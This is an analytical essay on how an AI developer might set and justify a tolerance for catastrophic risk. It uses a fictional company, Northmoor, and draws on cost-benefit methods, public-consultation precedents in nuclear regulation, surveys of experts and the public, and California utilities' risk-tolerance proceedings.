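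Break-even analysis makes it possible to act without agreeing on the probability. Northmoor's stricter safeguards cost $5 million a year and remove 90% of the risk, so they are worth buying if the average risk without them exceeds

$5 million / (0.9 × $14.2 billion) = about 1 in 2,600 a year

If the risk is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the average risk exceeds the break-even risk once the chance that it is 1 in 100 exceeds about 3%. People who put that chance at 5% and at 30% would both buy the safeguards. But they would still have to agree on the death toll, because if the event killed 10 million people, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 26 million.

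Robust decision making looks for an option that performs acceptably across many possible futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. An analyst varies the uncertain inputs, calculates how each option performs under each combination, and looks for conditions in which an option fails badly. The analyst can then improve the options and repeat the test. The table applies this method to Northmoor's three tolerances. For each future, it shows how much worse each tolerance would be than the best option, in millions of dollars a year.

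| Possible future | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is a tenth of the estimate | 0 | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Estimates are correct | 6.8 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Event kills 10,000 people | 129.6 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Risk is 100 times the estimate | 1,394.8 | 122.8 | 0 |

The strictest tolerance is never more than $9.6 million worse than the best choice, while the present one could be $122.8 million worse. But if the stricter safeguards also blocked $100 million worth of useful answers a year, the present tolerance would be more robust, because it would be at most $22.8 million worse than the best choice, compared with $109.6 million for the strictest.

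A real study would use thousands of futures and several measures of success. Someone would also have to choose which futures to include, and a company could leave out the ones that make it look bad. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants analysts to develop options with the people affected, which would help. Analysts use the method widely for climate and disaster risks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider it largely untested for frontier AI.

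Northmoor could also build aversion to large losses into the calculation, a choice that California's utilities have disputed. If the weight on each death doubled with every tenfold increase in the toll, each death in a 1,000-death event would count eight times as much as a death in a single-death accident. The stricter safeguards would then prevent the equivalent of $10.2 million of harm a year and would pass. A weight that rose in proportion to the death toll would match the steep Dutch limit on large accidents. With that weight, if each further tenfold cut in risk cost $5 million a year, Northmoor's best tolerance would be 1 in 10 million.

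Surveys alone may not identify the right weight. Millner shows that when analysts combine individual preferences, a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the result. A developer should choose the weight before seeing which products would pass, and should publish its choice.

### The cost of refusing to calculate

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that a company can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to value lives. If Northmoor declines to spend $5 million on stricter safeguards, it has still decided that the reduction in risk isn't worth the money. Collman and colleagues make a related case, even though they think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. They want developers to estimate the total risk to society and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They criticise Anthropic for publishing no analysis showing that its work reduces risk overall, and argue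 that companies should put numbers on their uncertainty even if the numbers are guesses.

Delay can also lead to deaths. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would hold back very large benefits. If Northmoor's models prevented five deaths a year through better medical advice, a six-month delay would lead to 2.5 deaths. If the delay cut the risk of the 1,000-death event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would save 0.09 expected lives a year and take 28 years to offset those deaths. If the event killed 10 million people instead, it would take about a day. With the 10% doubt included, the delay would take about two and a half years to offset the deaths in the 1,000-death case.

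The argument from delay therefore depends on the same disputed estimates as the argument for caution, and on what a company does with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger that a month of research would remove from later development with the danger from existing models during that month. Suppose that the remaining development carries a 5% risk of disaster and each month of research cuts it by a fiftieth, or 0.1 percentage points. Another month's pause is worth taking if existing models add less than 0.1 points of risk during it. This comparison covers only the danger, so Northmoor would also have to count the patients who lose by waiting. It also assumes that development resumes at its old pace, but a company that gains computing power during a pause may move faster afterwards.

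## What can public consultation settle, and how should it be run?

Northmoor, the fictional developer, can calculate what stricter safeguards would cost and how many expected deaths they would prevent. But it also has to decide how much worse one disaster with 1,000 deaths is than 1,000 separate deaths, and whether its users' gains justify a risk to people who never use its models. These are value judgements that calculation can't settle, and the people exposed to the risk have a claim to take part in them. Public consultation is one way to hear from those people, though it can't establish whether Northmoor's risk really is 1 in 10,000 a year.

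### Separate questions for experts and the public

How likely a harm is depends on facts, and people who study the subject are best placed to estimate it, even when they disagree. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to evaluate 24 risks from AI. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions within five years.

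People who accept the same risk estimate can still disagree about whether to go ahead, because that depends on what people get in return, who is in danger and whether they had a choice. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how an engineered virus might spread, but has no better claim to decide how much of that danger the bus driver should live with. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) divide the work in the same way, with a public authority setting an acceptable failure rate and engineers testing whether a system meets it.

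Polls often ask the public how likely a harm is, which is a question for experts, rather than how much risk they would accept. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Those answers don't show what risk voters would accept. A voter who expects extinction but ranks other issues higher may be resigned to it, doubt that politicians can prevent it, or not have thought much about the question.

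### Why ask the public at all?

One argument for consultation is that a company that endangers strangers seems to need something like the consent a surgeon needs before a risky operation. But Northmoor can't get individual consent from 100 million people, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could build a road or an airport either. Consultation is a weaker substitute that gives people a say in a decision without letting any one person block it.

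Fairness is a firmer reason to consult the public. If 90% of the victims of Northmoor's event would be non-users, the company and its customers would be deciding how much danger to impose on other people for their own benefit. Non-users might insist on a stricter limit, compensation, or a share of the benefits, and Northmoor is unlikely to think of all their objections on its own.

Members of the public also know things that experts don't. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, British officials restricted sales of sheep from the Cumbrian fells and expected the contamination to fade within weeks, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. The officials had relied on research on clay soils, and the fells were acid and peaty. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had warned scientists that penning hill sheep for an experiment would harm the animals and spoil the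 results. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a hospital manager who knows how few patients an intensive care unit could take in an epidemic.

Critics reply that a company's consultation can't confer the authority of a public body. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal, take comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. Voters can replace the politicians who oversee the agency. Northmoor chooses whom to invite and what to ask, can ignore the answer, and has no power over its competitors. Even a well-run consultation would give it evidence about which risks people accept, but not the authority to impose a risk on those who refuse it.

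The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, largely agrees. It writes that companies can be open about their thresholds, but that the final decision on trade-offs between risk and benefit requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". Until such structures exist, consultation is still useful because without it the company would decide with even less outside input. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include consultation throughout the process.

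### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics and spending to estimate how much risk people accept, instead of asking them. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, and that this balance showed what it considered acceptable.

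Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, he measured the benefit by what the average participant spent on them. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he used their contribution to a person's income. His main findings were:

- People accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.
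- Acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much can carry eight times the risk.
- The risk of death from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks.

The cube rule allows a useful technology more risk than cost-benefit analysis does. Under Northmoor's break-even formula, doubling the benefit only doubles the acceptable risk.

But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. A miner in a town with one employer hasn't shown, by taking the job, that the mine is safe enough. Starr's statistics also record what society tolerated in the past, including risks that it later decided to reduce. When Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975, they found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions behind them.

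For AI, people's behaviour reveals even less about which risks they accept. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has shown that it is worth the price to them, and perhaps the risk of bad advice. They haven't accepted a share in the risk of a biological attack, because that risk would be the same if they stopped using it. People who don't use chatbots haven't shown anything about which AI risks they accept.

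### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants put a number on each item's risk or benefit and said how much safer it would have to be before its risk was acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people take them voluntarily, whether scientists understand them and whether people dread them.

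Participants saw little connection between an activity's current risk and its benefit, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found a balance. They thought most of the current risks were too high. More beneficial activities carried more risk only after the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants called acceptable.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found a double standard for voluntary and involuntary risks, as Starr had. But people applied similar double standards to risks that were new, poorly understood or out of their control. Some of the same researchers later suggested that people may not object much to involuntariness itself, since involuntary risks also tend to be unfair or potentially catastrophic.

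Dread mattered most. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic, one of the five, reported that the more a hazard combined dread with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and lack of control, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. Only the experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths.

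Northmoor's event would be new and hard to understand, and it would kill many people, most of whom had not chosen the risk. These findings suggest that people would want a stricter limit on it than on a familiar hazard with the same expected death toll. Whether the company should defer to that preference is debatable, because some dread reflects things that matter, such as the damage a disaster does to a whole community, but some may come from vivid news coverage.

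Surveys have their own weaknesses. The sample in Oregon was small and unrepresentative, and its members could ask for safer power stations without paying a higher electricity bill. Respondents may also form opinions on the spot that a different wording of the question would have changed. Even a well-informed respondent can have nothing at stake, unlike someone who buys a motorcycle, who lives with the consequences but may misjudge the danger. A sound consultation therefore has to show people what they would give up under each option.

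### What public comment did to the US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals more than seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979:

1. In 1981 it sponsored two workshops to discuss what the goals should look like.
2. In February 1982 it published a draft, invited written comments and held four public meetings.
3. In March 1983 it issued a revised version and began a two-year trial, in which its staff tried the goals out on real plants.
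4. In August 1986 it adopted the final policy, after further advice from its committee of reactor safety experts.

The draft's health objectives limited the risk to people near a plant to 0.1% of comparable risks they already faced, and the final goals kept that figure. The final goals dropped the draft's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of a large core melt, and its rule of thumb that a safety improvement was worth up to $1,000 for each unit of collective radiation dose it avoided. The NRC instead proposed a guideline of 1 in a million a year for the chance of a large release of radioactive material, and asked its staff to examine it.

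It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the public comments, since the trial and the committee's advice came between the comments and the final text. Commenters did have a concrete proposal with numbers to criticize before the NRC had committed itself. But officials had chosen those numbers, and nobody asked a representative group of people near the plants what numbers they would have chosen.

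### From the Sizewell inquiry to "tolerable" risk

Britain's framework grew out of a dispute over Sizewell B, a reactor that the state-owned electricity board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. A public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. The government refused to fund objectors, but they could present evidence and cross-examine the board's witnesses.

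Layfield's report, published in 1987, supported the reactor. But he thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He preferred "tolerable" to "acceptable" because "acceptable" didn't convey how reluctantly people live with such risks.

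HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and invited comments. Another public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, let objectors challenge the document, and HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. HSE based the framework it applied to other industries in 2001 on this document.

The public process clearly changed what HSE disclosed and the language it used, but it had less effect on the risk limits. HSE based its upper limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, on roughly the highest risk that people in dangerous jobs ordinarily faced. Its limit for the public was ten times stricter and close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. This was a simple form of Starr's approach, and both limits were still in the 2001 framework.

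The British case is encouraging for an AI developer in one respect, because after the inquiry critics could argue about a number and the reasoning behind it, even if they lost. Before the inquiry, they could not easily contest the regulator's standard because the regulator had never set it out in one place.

### What experts have said about AI thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how to set thresholds for AI. Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD ran it jointly. They invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average score for statements about who should set thresholds, who should contribute and how to justify a limit on risk.

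| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should contribute | 1.43 |
| The people most affected should contribute | 1.04 |
| The public should contribute | 0.66 |
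| Base risk thresholds on expert opinions | 0.63 |
| Base them on thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Base them on people's revealed preferences | −0.02 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies mostly choose for themselves. They also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). They were less enthusiastic about involving the public than about involving any other contributor, and some explained that people without technical knowledge might have little to offer. That is a good reason to leave the probability estimates to experts, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from deciding how much risk is acceptable.

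The questionnaire blurred that distinction. Its statement about expert opinions referred to the level of risk that experts consider acceptable, so participants who agreed with it were also leaving the value judgement to experts. The questionnaire included Starr's method, revealed preferences, but no statement about asking the public what risk it would accept. The near-zero score for revealed preferences therefore doesn't show that the experts opposed using public attitudes.

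Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It had six open-ended questions, and 45 people and organisations answered. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. One participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

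The consultation gathered useful arguments, but 45 volunteers who heard about it through a blog post, email or LinkedIn can't represent the public. Neither exercise included a question about what level of risk is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues asked how to choose a limit, and they call their results suggestive.

### What the public has said about acceptable AI risk

An Australian survey comes closer. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025:

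- 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers suggest that many people would set a far stricter limit on risk than the economists' models of AI and growth, some of which justify extinction risks of several percent. The last answer is particularly informative because respondents were weighing the risk against a very large benefit.

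The aviation answer is harder to use, because "as safe as flying" can't serve as a tolerance until someone chooses the unit for measuring risk. A respondent who wants AI to be as safe as flying probably has in mind that airliners hardly ever crash, rather than a particular rate. Noetel adds the numbers afterwards, putting aviation's toll at about 150 deaths a year and the risk from AI, based on forecasters' estimates, at least 4,000 times higher. That multiple seems to compare expected deaths per year, since 4,000 times 150 is 600,000, or about five full Dreamliners a day. On that measure, Northmoor, with 0.1 expected deaths a year, would be 1,500 times safer than aviation, although it fails the Dutch limit on large accidents by a factor of 100,000.

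People who say they prefer a 0.5% risk in ten years to a 5% risk now may still find 0.5% unacceptable. Some might also change their minds if they considered a relative whose illness AI might help cure without the delay.

### What developers have asked

AI companies have run several public-input exercises, mostly about how their models should behave:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result.
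- In the same year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' behaviour and compared their views with its own written specification.
- Meta, working with Stanford University, brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss principles for chatbots.

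In a 2023 exercise closer to the subject of risk, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public. The answers could help a company rank its concerns. But no one asked participants in any of these exercises for the highest probability of disaster they would accept, or what they would want in return.

The difference matters because rules for behaviour don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Even if the public agreed unanimously that a chatbot should refuse to help with biological weapons, Northmoor would still have to decide whether a filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts is good enough. A company that cites a consultation on behaviour as public support for its risk tolerance is claiming support on a question the participants never considered.

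### A procedure Northmoor could follow

Northmoor should consult the public about its risk tolerance rather than about each new model. Developers release models every few months, while a serious consultation can take a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to whatever the company releases, so Northmoor could consult every two or three years, or sooner if its estimates changed sharply.

An outside body should choose the participants, partly because only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. It could draw about 100 people by lot, balanced by age, income, country and whether they use AI, and pay them for several days of discussion. It could also ask a separate random sample of 2,000 people the same questions, which would give percentages accurate to within about 2 points. A panel drawn from Northmoor's customers would leave out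 the people with the most reason to object, because most victims would be non-users.

An open invitation would attract people who already have strong views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a self-selected audience at Harvard, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question. The paper attributes the gap partly to who attended, but also to changes in wording, the use of answer ranges, and AI's progress between the surveys. Who takes part can also matter among experts. In the study by Schuett and colleagues, participants from the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70).

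Participants need Northmoor's estimate of the risk, the range of outside estimates, and an explanation of why they differ. They should hear from critics whom Northmoor didn't choose. They also need to know what safeguards cost, who would pay for them, and what the models do for people. The evidence for those benefits should not come from the sales department.

**How to put the probability.** The same risk can look trivial or alarming. Slovic and colleagues found in the 1970s that people were more inclined to wear seat belts after hearing the chance of dying over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100, than after hearing the tiny chance on a single trip. Northmoor's tolerance allows a similar choice:

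| Way of stating it | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of the event in a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance in ten years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance in 80 years | About 1 in 125 |
| One exposed person's average chance of dying from it in a year | 1 in a billion |
| Chance in a year, including the 10% doubt about the estimate | About 1 in 900 |
| Chance in 80 years, including that doubt | About 1 in 16 |

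The 80-year figures hold only if the risk stays the same for that long. A company that showed people only "1 in a billion" would mislead them, even though the figure is true. Participants should see several of these figures together, along with the death toll of 1,000 and the possibility of something worse.

"How much risk is acceptable?" is too abstract a question for the panel. Northmoor could instead offer the three tolerances from its cost-benefit analysis, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, with safeguards costing $4 million, $10 million and $15 million respectively. It should also offer a still stricter limit and the option of not releasing the models at all. The panel might well choose 1 in 100,000, although the cost-benefit analysis favoured 1 in 10,000. That would suggest that participants give extra weight to disasters or to people who gain nothing, rather than that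 they miscalculated. The company needs the consultation to find out whether they hold such views.

Northmoor should choose the rule for combining panellists' answers before it sees them, because the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose five panellists would accept yearly risks of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Their average is about 1 in 50, almost entirely because of the last person. The median is 1 in 10,000, but two of the five find that too loose. Similarly, a company could use the median to claim Australian support for a catastrophic risk of just under 1%, over the objections of half the respondents. For a risk imposed on people who didn't choose it, there is a good case for requiring more than a bare majority, for example by using the loosest limit that 80% of the panel would accept.

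Northmoor could promise in advance that if the panel's limit is stricter than its own, it will either adopt that limit or have its board publish reasons for not doing so within 60 days. In the second case, it would not release a more capable model until the board had published its reasons. Northmoor shouldn't promise to adopt a looser limit, because the panel can't waive the rights of people outside it and the company may have other reasons for caution.

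Northmoor should publish each distinct objection, including those it rejects, along with its reply and any resulting change. If non-users object that they gain nothing, citing the total benefit to society doesn't answer them. Northmoor would have to show what they gain, offer them something or tighten the limit. The panel should then meet again and publish its own view of the replies.

### How consultation becomes a formality

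In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American policy official, ranked forms of public involvement by how much power they give people to change the result. She placed consultation in the middle and classed it as tokenism, because officials who ask for opinions need not act on them.

Timing often decides whether a consultation can change a company's plans. If Northmoor consults after it has built its safeguards, signed up customers and announced a launch date, a stricter limit would cost it far more than $5 million, and its managers will look for reasons to dismiss the proposal. A company can also restrict a consultation's influence by asking only about matters it doesn't mind changing. It might invite comments on the wording of its safety framework while treating the level of risk as a technical matter for its own staff.

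Unequal resources have a similar effect. A company can pay experts to work on its case for months, while its critics may have to read several hundred pages in their spare time. The objectors at Sizewell faced that problem. California's utility regulator can order utilities to reimburse consumer groups that contribute substantially to a proceeding. Northmoor could pay into an independent fund for its critics.

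A large number of comments doesn't prove that the public took part, either. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments when it consulted on internet regulation in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. An open web form measures who is willing to organise. This is another reason to rely on a panel drawn by lot and to treat open comments as a source of arguments rather than votes.

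Outside assessors can encourage companies to consult only as a formality if they give credit just for having a process. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this weakness in their own scoring. Assessors would make it harder to score well without real consultation if they also asked for the original question, the list of those invited, the company's risk tolerance before and after, and its reasons for rejecting any advice.

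## What happened when California's utilities were asked to justify their risk tolerance?

Private gas and electricity companies in California have argued for about a decade with their regulator and their customers' advocates over risk tolerance, mostly in public filings. The companies have never had to meet an explicit limit on the risk of a deadly fire or explosion. Unusually, the customers' advocates accuse the companies of wanting too little risk, because a company can profit from a stricter tolerance as well as a looser one.

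### From San Bruno to a postponed standard

In September 2010, a gas pipeline owned by PG&E exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the prices that private utilities may charge, then changed how it reviews safety spending. Every few years, each utility files a general rate case, which asks the Commission to approve the amount it wants to collect from customers. Under rules the Commission adopted in 2014, a large utility must first file a report that identifies its main risks, proposes safety measures and compares its plan with at least two alternatives.

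These reports estimate how much risk each measure removes, but the Commission has no rule for how much may remain. In November 2024 its staff proposed that a working group, including the utilities and consumer groups, agree on a tolerance representing "the residents of California". The group would express it as curves showing the largest acceptable loss at each probability. Each hazard would have separate curves for different kinds of harm, such as deaths, power cuts and financial damage.

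The Commission didn't adopt the proposal. In August 2025 it agreed to address risk tolerance in a separate proceeding, as the Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a residents' group that campaigns on wildfires, had suggested. It defined risk tolerance as the maximum residual risk that customers would find acceptable, weighed against the cost of reducing it further. It also ordered the large utilities to report on how other industries set their risk tolerance.

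The new proceeding opened in April 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) lists the questions the proceeding should settle, including whether to adopt a binding standard or a more flexible framework, whether to cover only catastrophes, and whether to compare utility risks with the risks of daily life. Commission staff are due to publish a new proposal on 16 November 2026. The commission aims to issue a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027, 17 years after the San Bruno pipeline explosion.

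### A survey by the companies under review

Southern California Edison, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E wrote the report on other industries themselves and filed it in the new proceeding on 31 July 2026. The report, which they called a survey, is a review of published literature. For each industry, it covers whether there is a risk tolerance threshold, whether a regulator sets it, how companies set their own if no regulator does, and how they apply and update it.

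The utilities found that regulators often set a baseline and companies add their own limits. On catastrophes, they found no regulator in commercial aviation or nuclear power, the industries they consider most like their own, that tells companies to manage to "expected value" (the average loss) alone. They also found no utility commission anywhere that requires a risk-neutral approach to catastrophes, which gives large losses no extra weight.

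This is weaker support for extra weight than it appears. The utilities don't name a commission that requires extra weight either. A regulator can also limit catastrophes without being especially averse to large ones. For example, the numerical safety goals for US nuclear plants limit the average risk to people nearby, so they treat one large accident the same as several small ones with the same total toll. The survey also repeats, almost word for word and without a source, that each of the aviation, chemicals, mining, oil and gas, autonomous vehicle and dam industries "demonstrates a clear preference" for managing catastrophic events proactively.

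The California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Directing Filing of Additional Information Within 10 Days* (2026), issued on 11 August, ordered the utilities to file any notes they had made on the literature for the report. It also required them to explain whether they had used any of the surveyed approaches in their own safety plans or rate cases.

### What the utilities disclosed about themselves

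The Commission had also ordered the utilities to explain how each one currently decides how much risk to accept. They replied with one joint description. Committees of executives, engineers, financial analysts and regulatory experts oversee the risk thresholds, using probability models and charts that score likelihood and severity. The companies revise their tolerance after incidents or policy changes. Wildfire scores may influence which power lines a company strengthens and when it cuts off power to prevent a fire.

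The utilities pointed to earlier filings for company-specific examples. Southern California Edison discussed risk tolerance for dam failure and wildfire in 2022, PG&E devoted a section to it in 2024, and SoCalGas and SDG&E covered it in their 2025 filing on measuring risk. The survey doesn't give any company's maximum acceptable probability of a deadly accident.

The Commission does set a numerical tolerance for electricity prices. Changes in market conditions should have no more than a 1-in-20 chance of raising PG&E's average rate by over 10% compared with the forecast. The utilities choose how to measure this risk and how to hedge against it. The rule puts numbers on both the harm and its probability, as Campos and colleagues recommend for AI. It was probably easier to set than a limit on fires, because energy markets produce price data every day and nobody had to decide how many deaths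 were acceptable.

### The benefit-cost ratio

Without a risk tolerance, the argument over safety spending is largely about each measure's benefit-cost ratio, which is the value of the harm it prevents divided by its cost. The Commission is considering whether to set a minimum ratio of 1, and whether to exempt measures that the law requires.

Even this simple ratio depends on how the analyst treats savings. Burying a power line, for example, reduces the cost of trimming trees. In a related case about plans to bury lines, the utilities want to subtract such savings from the project's cost, while Commission staff would add them to its benefits. The table applies both methods to an invented project that costs $100 million and prevents $80 million of harm.

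| Maintenance savings | Ratio if savings reduce the cost | Ratio if savings add to the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $60 million | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| $110 million | −8.0 | 1.9 |

As long as the savings are smaller than the cost, the two methods agree on which projects reach 1. But the utilities' method makes projects with large savings look much better, and gives the best project of all a negative ratio. The utilities proposed a minimum value for the cost to prevent negative ratios. In an August brief, the Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026) replied that this would only hide the distortion, which also affects positive ratios.

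Costs are in dispute too. The Public Advocates Office (2026), the branch of the Commission that represents customers, warns that a utility may count only the cost of installation and leave out later maintenance, taxes and the shareholders' return, all of which customers pay for. The office also objects that a utility may choose which two alternatives to compare with its plan, and can leave out a cheaper one with a much better ratio.

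### Extra weight for large losses

Utilities may also multiply large losses before they calculate the ratio, a step the Commission calls risk scaling. Suppose a project costs $200 million and prevents $40 million of expected losses, all from fires in the range above $1 billion. Its ratio is 0.2. PG&E multiplies losses in that range by 7.5, so the project would count as preventing $300 million and its ratio would be 1.5. Northmoor, the fictional AI developer, could use the same multiplier to justify its stricter safeguards, whose ratio would rise from about 0.26 to about 1.9.

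PG&E took the figure of 7.5 from a catastrophe bond issued on its behalf in August 2018. Investors in such a bond lose money if a specified disaster happens, and in return they are paid more than their expected loss. For the bonds PG&E reviewed, the ratio of price to expected loss ranged from 5.4 to 23.

The Mussey Grade Road Alliance argues that this market is weak evidence of customers' risk tolerance. Only nine wildfire bonds had been issued by late 2025, all for California, and their prices reflect the caution of a few investors. Commission staff had accepted PG&E's method because they assumed PG&E would buy this protection and pass the cost on to customers. But PG&E has insured itself with customers' money since 2023, under an agreement that bars it from buying such bonds.

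PG&E may also be counting the danger of rare, very large fires twice. Its model already has a fat tail, with losses of up to $100 billion, about five times those of the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E replies that the model may still underestimate the risk, partly because of where it cuts off the largest losses. That concern is reasonable, but it supports testing higher cut-offs rather than using a multiplier taken from a bond price. The Commission found in 2024 that utilities don't need risk scaling to deal with uncertainty.

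SDG&E instead converts losses into "equivalent fatalities" and weights them with a curve drawn from research on accidents that kill many people. The curve's exponent is 1.47, which, read as the slope of an F-N curve, is about midway between a neutral line and the steep Dutch one. With this weighting, the worst loss in SDG&E's estimates reaches $211 billion. The Alliance objects that SDG&E also applies this measure of aversion to mass death to burned property, a practice the Alliance found in no other industry.

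Commission staff also doubted SDG&E's method. The Public Advocates Office quotes the staff's finding that the scaling "primarily serves to increase" the ratios rather than to guide priorities. If the Commission allows extra weight at all, the office wants every utility to use the same method, because otherwise a project could pass at one company and fail at another that faces the same risk.

Whether a regulator should give large losses extra weight is not settled. US federal guidance from 2003 told agencies to assume risk neutrality unless they could justify something else. A 2023 revision reversed this, but the government withdrew it in 2025. The Commission has taken a middle course since August 2025. A utility that models rare, extreme losses statistically and then gives them extra weight must also publish its results without the extra weight.

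### How a utility can profit from a stricter tolerance

The Utility Reform Network (TURN, 2026), a consumer group, argues that a utility will ask for a risk tolerance as close to zero as it can get. One reason is that customers pay for the safeguards, which also protect shareholders from lawsuits. Burying a power line, for example, removes the danger that the utility will have to pay for a fire because it trimmed trees carelessly.

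The other reason is that the company earns a return on what it builds. When it buries a line, it adds the cost to its rate base, the assets on which the Commission lets it earn a profit. PG&E's allowed return on shareholders' money was about 10.25% in 2025. If shareholders financed half of a $1 billion project, they would earn about $51 million in the first year. The company generally earns no return on tree trimming, which is an operating expense. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this bias towards capital spending, which arises only when the allowed return is higher than the return investors require.

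TURN's argument shows that the utilities have a motive, but not that any particular project is unnecessary. The utilities also have good reason to be cautious, since PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Their incentive can also change once the Commission approves a budget, because a company that spends less than the budget may keep some of the difference. A utility could therefore argue for a strict tolerance when it asks for money and then have a reason to work to a looser one.

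The measure that removes the most risk can also be slower to protect people. According to the Public Advocates Office, PG&E has buried more than 1,250 miles of line since 2021, replacing about 1,000 miles of overhead line. Southern California Edison put insulated wires on about 7,110 miles between 2018 and March 2026. Suppose insulating a line takes one year and removes 70% of its fire risk, while burying it takes five years and removes 98%. Over ten years, the insulated line would carry 3.7 years' worth of the original risk and the buried line 5.1. Over 40 years, the totals would be 12.7 and 5.7, making burial far better. The office wants utilities to count the risk people face while waiting for construction.

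### Should there be a standard at all?

TURN doubts that any single tolerance could represent California's customers. Someone living beside a power line in dry hills may want far more protection than someone in a distant city. Many households also struggle with their bills, and TURN argues that the risk they can tolerate depends on how much safety they can afford. In the figures TURN filed in January 2025, more than a third of the PG&E and SDG&E customers on a low-income discount were behind on payments.

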